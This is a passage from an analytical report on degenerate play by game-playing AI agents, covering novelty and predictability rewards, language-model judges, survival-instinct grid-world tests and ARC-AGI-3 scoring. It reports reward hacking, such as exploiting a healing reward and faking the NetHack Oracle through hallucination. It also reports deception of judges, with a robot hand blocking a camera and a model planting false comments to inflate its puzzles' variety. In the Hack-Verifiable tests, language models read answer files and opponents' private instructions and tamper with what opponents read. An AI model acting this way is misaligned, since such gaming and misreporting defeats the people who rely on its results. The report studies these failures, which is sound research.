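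Novelty rewards do not run out if the agent finds something random to watch. For example, a television might switch to one of M equally likely channels whenever the agent presses a button. Even a perfect predictor can give each channel a probability of only 1/M. If the reward is the negative logarithm of that probability, which is the more general form of the reward above, the agent earns log M for every press. With 32 channels, that is about 3.5 per press, while the agent earns nothing in a corridor that the predictor has fully learned.

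Burda and colleagues put such a television in a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms, where reaching the farthest room earned a reward of 1. Without the television, agents trained only on that reward never found the room, while agents that also had a curiosity reward usually learned to reach it every time. Adding the television drastically slowed the curious agents' learning, although some still learned to reach the room consistently with long enough training.

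The researchers had not noticed this problem in the ordinary games. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* had tried to avoid such distractions by ignoring changes that the agent does not cause and that do not affect it. That should help with leaves moving in the wind, but not with a television when the agent has the remote control.

### Water, flowers and healing in Pokémon Red

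Whidden came across a similar problem in an ordinary game, Pokémon Red. In this 1996 role-playing game, the player explores a large map, collects creatures and trains them to fight. Whidden described one of his early agents to Dharna and colleagues. His program kept shrunken screenshots and rewarded the agent whenever the current screen differed from all of them by more than a set threshold.

The agent quickly learned to leave the starting room, but then stayed in one part of the first town, where the water and flowers were animated and other characters walked around. A small scene like this can produce many different images. If the water and flowers each cycled independently through four frames, and two characters could each stand on any of 20 squares, a single view would have 4 × 4 × 20 × 20 = 6,400 versions.

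Whidden raised the threshold so that these small differences no longer counted, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map. A threshold set too high could make the agent miss new places that look much like old ones. Dharna and colleagues suggest that an agent given a more abstract description of the screen would not have fixated on the flowers, but might find another source of endless novelty in that description.

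*Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (Pleines, Addis and colleagues, 2025), which Whidden co-wrote, measured novelty by map position. The agent earned 0.005 the first time it stepped on each square in an episode, so watching flowers earned nothing. It also earned 2 for each event, such as winning an important battle, and smaller amounts for healing its creatures and raising their levels. Once the team's levels added up to 22, the researchers cut the reward for further levels to a quarter to discourage the agent from repeatedly fighting weak creatures.

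Without the exploration reward, agents stayed near the start and reached none of the study's milestones. When it was ten times as large, they rarely defeated Brock, the first major opponent, and avoided battles and menus to save steps for walking. The increase cut the relative value of an event from 400 new squares to 40, so an agent could gain less from a battle that took more than 40 button presses than from using those presses to explore.

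The healing reward caused a different failure. It was 2.5 times the fraction of a creature's health that the agent restored, and losing health carried no penalty. Reviving one creature from almost no health therefore earned nearly 2.5, more than winning an important battle. Agents that started with Bulbasaur reached the cave after Brock in 94% of episodes but never got to the next city, which agents in the other versions of the experiment reached in 53% to 93% of episodes. Pleines and colleagues attribute the Bulbasaur agents' failure to exploiting the healing reward. Crafter's health reward removes this incentive by subtracting as much for lost health as it adds for recovery.

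Mudireddy and Patibandla (2026) report in *PokeRL* that Pokémon Red agents still often repeat actions, open menus over and over or wander aimlessly. They built several safeguards against loops into a system for three early tasks: leaving the house, reaching the tall grass and winning the first battle against a rival.

### Rewarding predictability

It may seem odd to reward an agent for avoiding surprises, since hiding is an obvious way to do it. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, argue that this depends on the game. Their method, whose name stands for surprise minimizing reinforcement learning, rewards the agent for reaching states that resemble those it has already seen in the same episode:

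r(sₜ) = log pₜ₋₁(sₜ)

Here pₜ₋₁ is a probability model fitted to the episode's earlier states. Suppose the model treats each square of a Tetris board separately, and one square has been empty 90% of the time. If the square is empty again, it contributes log 0.9, or about −0.1, to the reward. If it is filled, it contributes log 0.1, or about −2.3. An agent that starts with an empty board therefore loses reward as the board fills up.

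In Tetris, the pieces keep coming whatever the agent does, so the only way to keep the board familiar is to clear rows. After training, Berseth and colleagues' agent played almost perfectly and did not lose, doing as well as an agent penalized for losing. Two kinds of novelty-seeking agent built increasingly varied patterns of blocks instead of clearing rows, and their results got worse with training.

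The result was similar in Take Cover, the Doom scenario where monsters throw fireballs. The SMiRL agent learned to dodge because being hit produced unusual images, while the novelty-seeking agents got worse at avoiding damage.

If the agent could pause Tetris, as Murphy's program did, it would have no reason to keep playing. The unchanging screen would soon become almost perfectly predictable, and clearing rows could only add surprises.

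Berseth and colleagues call an environment unstable if disruptive events keep happening even when the agent does nothing purposeful. In a stable environment, an agent can avoid surprises by doing very little. To tell the two apart, they measured the entropy of the states an agent visited, which is higher when the states are more varied and less predictable. The table shows how this entropy differed from random play for a novelty-seeking agent and for SMiRL. A negative sum of the two differences suggests an unstable game, in which the agent has to act to keep its states predictable.

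| Game | Novelty-seeking agent | SMiRL | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defend the Line (Doom) | −0.3 | −43.1 | −43.4 |
| Tetris | 1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| Take Cover (Doom) | −1.2 | −7.3 | −8.5 |
| Space Invaders | 1.9 | −10.2 | −8.3 |
| Riverraid | −5.5 | 5.8 | 0.3 |
| Gravitar | 30.8 | −26.5 | 4.3 |
| Berzerk | 17.2 | −2.9 | 14.3 |

Berseth and colleagues expected SMiRL to play most Atari games poorly, because most of the games they measured did not have a clearly negative sum. The sum is only a rough guide. In Riverraid, SMiRL's states were more varied than those of random play, so the agent failed at its objective. In Gravitar, it greatly reduced the variety of its states, but the figure cannot show whether it flew skilfully or idled.

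In HauntedHouse, another game used to test SMiRL, the agent plays actively at first and then hides. Enemies chase the agent, which can escape through doors into a safe room. The doors move between episodes, so the agent has to search for them and face more surprises at first to have fewer later. SMiRL alone did not explore enough to find the room, but it succeeded with an added bonus for novelty. Once the agent is inside, its predictability reward gives it no reason to leave.

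### Progress as a language model judges it

Neither novelty nor predictability makes use of what people know about a game. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, drew on that knowledge by having a language model compare events in NetHack. The language model did not choose any moves. Their method has three steps:

1. The researchers collected messages that the game displayed while other agents played, such as "The door opens." Llama 2, an openly available language model of the time, compared about 500,000 pairs and chose the message that suggested better play, or neither.
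2. They trained a small neural network to give each message m a number r(m) that fitted these choices. The probability of preferring message a to message b is exp(r(a))/(exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))), so a message rated 1 higher should win about 73% of the time.
3. They used these numbers as the reward for a reinforcement learning agent, either alone or together with a reward from the game.

The researchers also had to stop the agent from repeatedly triggering highly rated messages to collect more reward. They set the reward for the lower-rated half of messages to zero and divided the rest by the cube of the number of times the message had appeared in the episode. A message worth 1 the first time is then worth 1/8 the second time and 1/27 the third, so its total reward never exceeds about 1.2, however often it appears. Without this division, the agent got stuck in endless loops, trying to use armour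 and weapons although the available actions did not allow it.

An agent trained only on the language model's judgements got a higher NetHack score than one trained on the score. It killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer. The agent trained on the score collected gold and hurried down the dungeon before its character was strong enough to fight the monsters there. This is the opposite of the camping in the 2021 competition, so the effect of a score reward also depends on the agent and how it learns.

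A NetHack character starts with a pet, and killing it earns points and stops it from making kills that the player could have scored. The agent trained on the score killed its pet in 99.4% of games, compared with 33.4% for the agent trained on Llama 2's judgements, although the second figure varied widely between training runs.

The judgements were not independent of the score, however, because the standard prompt told Llama 2 to prefer agents that maximised it, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going downstairs. Without that instruction the agent still did well, but not as well. Changing the prompt could also change the style of play. Asking for combat raised the number of kills by 150%, but also made the reward function favour attacking the pet.

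### The hallucinated Oracle

Klissarov and colleagues also tested the method on finding the Oracle, a character several levels down in the dungeon. Learning agents had never made real progress on this task without human demonstrations. The game software gave a reward of 50 for reaching the Oracle, in addition to the reward based on Llama 2's judgements. Klissarov and colleagues reported a success rate of about 30% in their 2023 paper, while Dharna and colleagues give 40%.

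The researchers watched the agent play and found that it almost never left the first level. It survived there for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a kind of monster, which it killed and ate. Eating the mold makes the agent's character hallucinate, so other monsters look like random creatures. The agent then stayed near a monster without attacking it until the monster looked like the Oracle. The software checked only the nearby character's appearance, so it counted the task as complete.

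Hallucination is a normal part of NetHack, so the fault was in the test for success. The language model's judgements helped the agent become good enough to exploit that test, although they did not directly reward the false Oracle. An agent trained only on the reward for reaching the Oracle did not discover the trick. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", where two rewards together can lead to unwanted behaviour even if neither does so alone.

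Two follow-up experiments support this explanation. When the researchers required the agent to reach the Oracle without hallucinating, it still succeeded in some games, though less often. When they kept the original test but reworded Llama 2's prompt with little change in meaning, the agent learned to go down through the dungeon as intended. It would have been hard to predict from reading the two prompts that only one would lead the agent to the loophole.

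### What the judge can see

People can also judge play directly. In a method that Christiano and others published in 2017, a person repeatedly watches two short clips of an agent and picks the better one. A neural network learns a reward from these choices, much as in Motif. According to Klissarov and colleagues, the method produced strong play and faster learning in Atari games.

An agent rewarded for judged progress only has to look successful. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which a robot hand was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it seemed to be holding the object. The researchers solved this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. A game agent could exploit the same weakness if the clips being judged left out something important, such as whether it had collected the same points a minute earlier.

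Motif's language model had even less information than a person watching a clip, because it judged single messages without images or history. It also tended to favor longer messages. Dividing the reward by the message count partly made up for the missing history, but only when the message's wording stayed the same.

The text a language model reads can also mislead it. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2024 system in which one language model wrote programming puzzles and another sorted them by the skills they required, to produce as much variety as possible. In one test, the first model added comments claiming that simple puzzles involved advanced skills. The second model copied these claims, so the collection appeared far more varied than it was. The researchers fixed this by showing the second model only the code. The same could happen in a game if a model judged how interesting an agent's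 play was from the agent's own description.

### Whether the play was richer

| The agent earns reward for | A cheap way to earn it | Play when it worked well |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes it cannot predict | Watching something random | Explored 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. |
| Familiar states | Staying where nothing happens | Cleared rows in Tetris and dodged fireballs in Doom |
| Messages a language model prefers | Repeating a preferred message | Fought, gained experience and survived longer in NetHack |
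| Clips a person prefers | Looking successful on camera | Played Atari games well |

None of these rewards is safer than the others in every game. Seeking novelty hurts an agent in Tetris but leads it to new levels in Super Mario Bros. An agent rewarded for avoiding surprises can score well by staying in a quiet room, where a curious agent would earn little. Before choosing a reward, a designer can therefore look for the easiest way to earn it in that game, and either remove that method or make it stop earning reward after the first few times.

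It is harder to tell whether these agents played with more variety than agents trained on survival or score. Burda and colleagues mostly judged their Atari agents by score, and Berseth and colleagues counted deaths, damage and cleared rows. Those results show that an agent can do well on such measures without being trained on them, but they give little evidence of how varied its play was. Klissarov and colleagues provide more evidence, because they also compared kills, experience, gold, depth and length of life.

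## Language-model agents asked to survive or score

A language model can play a game if other software, called a harness, describes the screen to it and carries out the actions it chooses. The model usually receives its objective in words, such as an instruction to win. It has also trained on a lot of text about how people play, so it starts with much of the knowledge that human players brought to the platform game described at the start of this report.

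Reinforcement learning keeps changing a policy to earn more reward, but most language models do not change while they play. They choose each action from the instructions, their notes and the recent history. Such an agent will not gradually drift into a high-reward loop. It has to work out that the loop earns a lot of reward, or come across it and remember it.

However, developers train many of these models beforehand with reinforcement learning on subjects such as mathematics and coding. Dharna and colleagues argue that training on internet-scale data has not solved the problem of exploited objectives and can make it worse.

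### Three causes of a loop

An agent that keeps walking between the same two rooms may be collecting points, may have forgotten that it already searched both, or may be avoiding danger in a third room. A transcript of its actions and written reasoning can help tell these causes apart.

| Cause | Signs in the transcript | Change that should end the loop |
|---|---|---|
| The objective pays for it | Score or survival time keeps rising, and the agent plans the next round | Stop rewarding repeats |
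| The agent has lost track | It treats familiar places as new or repeats tests it has already done | Give it a better record of earlier play |
| The agent is over-cautious | It knows the way forward but retreats from a danger it overrates | Remove the danger |

Making the change and running the game again is a stronger test than reading the model's stated reasons, which may not be what led to its action. Some models do not show their reasoning at all. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize had to run OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in a separate mode that prompted it to describe its thinking.

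### Agents that were not told to survive

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) tested eight models in a grid world where agents die if they run out of energy. Moving uses 2 units, staying put uses 1, and each food source provides 50. The prompt explained these rules and told the agents that they could share energy or kill other agents to take theirs, but it did not tell them to survive.

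In one experiment, the agents were also told to go north and collect a treasure within 20 steps. The route was either safe or led through a poison area, in which case the prompt warned that an agent stepping on the poison would soon die. The table shows how often five of the models complied and their average number of hesitations, meaning actions near the edge of the poison area that did not take the agent north.

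| Model | Complied, safe route | Complied, poison | Hesitations, safe route | Hesitations, poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 33% | 0.0 | 11.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100% | 33% | 0.0 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 33% | 9.3 | 11.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 1.8 | 0.2 |

GPT-4o went straight to the treasure when the route was safe, so the poison almost certainly caused its hesitation in the other version. GPT-4o-mini hesitated nearly as much on the safe route as on the poisoned one, so the poison explains little of its behaviour. The two agents hesitated in much the same way in the poison version, so that version alone would not have revealed this difference.

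It is less clear that GPT-4o was too cautious. The models that always complied advanced only 6.7 on average in the poison version, compared with about 13 to 14 on the safe route, which suggests they died before reaching the treasure. If so, entering the poison achieved nothing. A better test of caution would let the agent reach the treasure at some risk.

The samples were also small. Masumori and Ikegami do not state the number of trials, but their percentages and standard deviations are consistent with six per condition. If that is right, GPT-4o went from complying in six trials to complying in two, and GPT-4o-mini went from three to two.

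In another experiment, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. An agent that just waited would die after about 20 steps. With the original prompt, GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83% of trials, but this fell to 17% when the prompt also described the model as a player in a simulation game. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half of the trials with either prompt. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared energy in 83% of trials with the original prompt.

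Masumori and Ikegami conclude that models acquire survival instincts from human text and that larger models are more aggressive. Their results fit the claim about size poorly, since GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked. The prompt also described killing as a way to get energy, so some models may have taken the scenario for a survival game.

When food was plentiful, GPT-4.1-mini's agents mostly stayed where they were once they had enough energy and the population had reached its limit of 60, while GPT-4o's agents continued to explore. Standing still uses little energy in this world, so a reward for survival would have favoured it. The agents had no stated goal, so neither behaviour counts as a failure.

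A sample transcript shows an agent standing still for no obvious benefit. It had 343 units of energy, reported no threats and could see ten food sources. The nearest was two moves away and would have provided 50 units while using 4, but the agent stayed put. Its notes from the previous three steps were almost identical, and each began by continuing the same observation. None of the three causes in the table fits this case well. The agent may have been copying its own earlier notes, much as the Minecraft imitators tended to stay idle once they had paused.

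### A score that counts actions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The prompt tells the model that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but the model has to discover the rules and what counts as winning. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the games, scores each completed level as

S = (h/a)².

Here a is the number of actions the agent took, and h is roughly the median number taken by people who completed the level on their first attempt. A cap limits the credit for using fewer actions than h. If h is 20, an agent that takes 20 actions scores 100%, one that takes 40 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 4%. The testers stop an agent at five times h, and an unfinished level scores 0. Later levels count for more.

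This leaves little to gain from stalling or farming. Nothing in the game changes until the agent acts, so it cannot run down a clock by waiting, and it can think without using up actions. Wasted moves lower the score for a level, and an agent that never finishes gets 0, whether it loses or wanders until the testers stop it. Each level counts only once. Penalties for every step can make an early death the best choice, but under this formula a slow finish always scores more than giving up.

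However, the formula treats exploration the same as idleness. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that exploratory actions lower the score quadratically. That penalty is reasonable for a puzzle with a definite solution, but in a game like Minecraft it would treat exploring the terrain as wasted effort.

The formula also gives the models no direct incentive, because they do not know how the testers score them and cannot see their scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports this and examines why the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model made so little progress in the games. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a list of moves and brief notes. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped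 the oldest part.

OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and used summaries instead of deletions. On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. The model and the games were the same, so this is good evidence that the model had been losing track. But OpenAI had an interest in the result, gave figures only for both changes together and did not count loops. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores use one standard set-up to keep comparisons between companies fair.

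Scores have risen quickly since the benchmark came out in March 2026, when the best model scored 0.5%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for Astra at its highest effort setting when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. With its reasoning preserved, Astra scored 98.6% at the same setting and used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. In December, the news report *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gave scores of 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra with a special set-up of this kind and 72.56% for the winner of a separate competition. An agent that wasted many moves could not get close to 100%, so the best models now waste few in these games.

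### Games with planted shortcuts

Models that can finish a game efficiently may also be good at finding ways around it. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, tested this with Hack-Verifiable TextArena, a collection of text games in which they planted shortcuts. The agents could access computer files as well as the game, and the software automatically recorded any use of a shortcut. In the main test, each of 12 models played 21 games, with five runs of three rounds per game, and kept its memory of earlier rounds within a run.

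| Shortcut | Average share of runs | Highest share |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up the answer | 12.7% | 56.3% (Grok 4.1 Fast) |
| Exploiting a mistake in the game's rules | 34.8% | 50% (Qwen 3.6 Plus) |
| Reading the opponent's private instructions | 17.5% | 60% (GLM-5.1) |
| Tampering with what the opponent reads | 3.8% | 31.4% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

The average rate across the four kinds of shortcut ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. A model's rate for one kind poorly predicted its rates for the others. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate for exploiting mistakes in the rules, at 8%, and the highest for tampering.

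Some of these cases may have been innocent. The standard prompt did not forbid looking at other files, and an agent could open one while exploring. But some transcripts show models recognising a rule and then planning to get around it. Models also took shortcuts more often in harder games, such as a word game with two guesses instead of six.

Roth and colleagues tested whether using a shortcut once makes a model more likely to use it again. They had GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each complete 20 runs of ten rounds of the word-guessing game Wordle. The models often needed several rounds to find the hidden answer, but once they had used it, they nearly always did so again. Roth and colleagues call this behaviour addictive.

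Memory could explain it equally well. Suppose an agent finds the answer file in round 5 in half of the runs and uses it in every round from then on. It would use the shortcut in 30% of all rounds, but in 100% of the rounds after the first use, because it knew where to look. To separate the two explanations, researchers could tell every agent at the start where the file is.

In a related experiment, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 read the answer in every run when the prompt told them where it was, and never when they had to find it themselves. This suggests that having the location matters a great deal, although the prompt may have seemed to permit reading the answer. Even so, the runs in which they didn't read it are only weak evidence that they would have left a shortcut unused if they had found one.

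Roth and colleagues also made survival part of the objective. In some prompts, they told the model that its existence depended on winning and that another model would replace it if it lost. This made little difference to how often the models used shortcuts, and Claude and Gemini used them less under pressure.

### Whether knowing how people play helps

Knowledge of games helps models make progress. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed using only images of the screen, and it did not need the rewards for new squares and healing that the Pokémon Red agents trained on. It also completed a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's training cutoff. But these are individual successes, and OpenAI does not report how often the model stalled or looped along the way.

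The same knowledge can mislead a model in an unfamiliar game. ARC Prize studied 160 replays by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, earlier models that scored below 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3. The models often mistook new games for familiar ones such as Tetris or Breakout and wasted actions testing rules that did not apply. In one game, Opus treated changes in the top row as progress and pursued them. It had in effect created its own proxy objective, as Murphy's program did when it treated any rising number in the console's memory as a sign of winning.

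A model may also know what people would consider fair and still not play that way. When Roth and colleagues explicitly forbade unintended shortcuts, all five models they tested used them less but did not stop entirely. People do not always play as intended either. The ARC Prize Foundation paid its human testers a fixed fee plus $5 for each game they solved, and a few rushed, abandoning hard games to try more easy ones. The foundation excluded their sessions from its analysis.

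Language models still play degenerately even though they know how people play, but they tend to fail differently from agents trained only on a game's reward. They are less likely to stand still out of ignorance of what the game is about, and more likely to misread the goal, forget what they have tried or deliberately take a shortcut. It is unknown whether they also exploit their objectives less often, because none of these studies compared the two kinds of agent under the same objective. No study included a model told simply to stay alive in a game with a safe place to wait, which would be the most direct test of a survival objective given in words.
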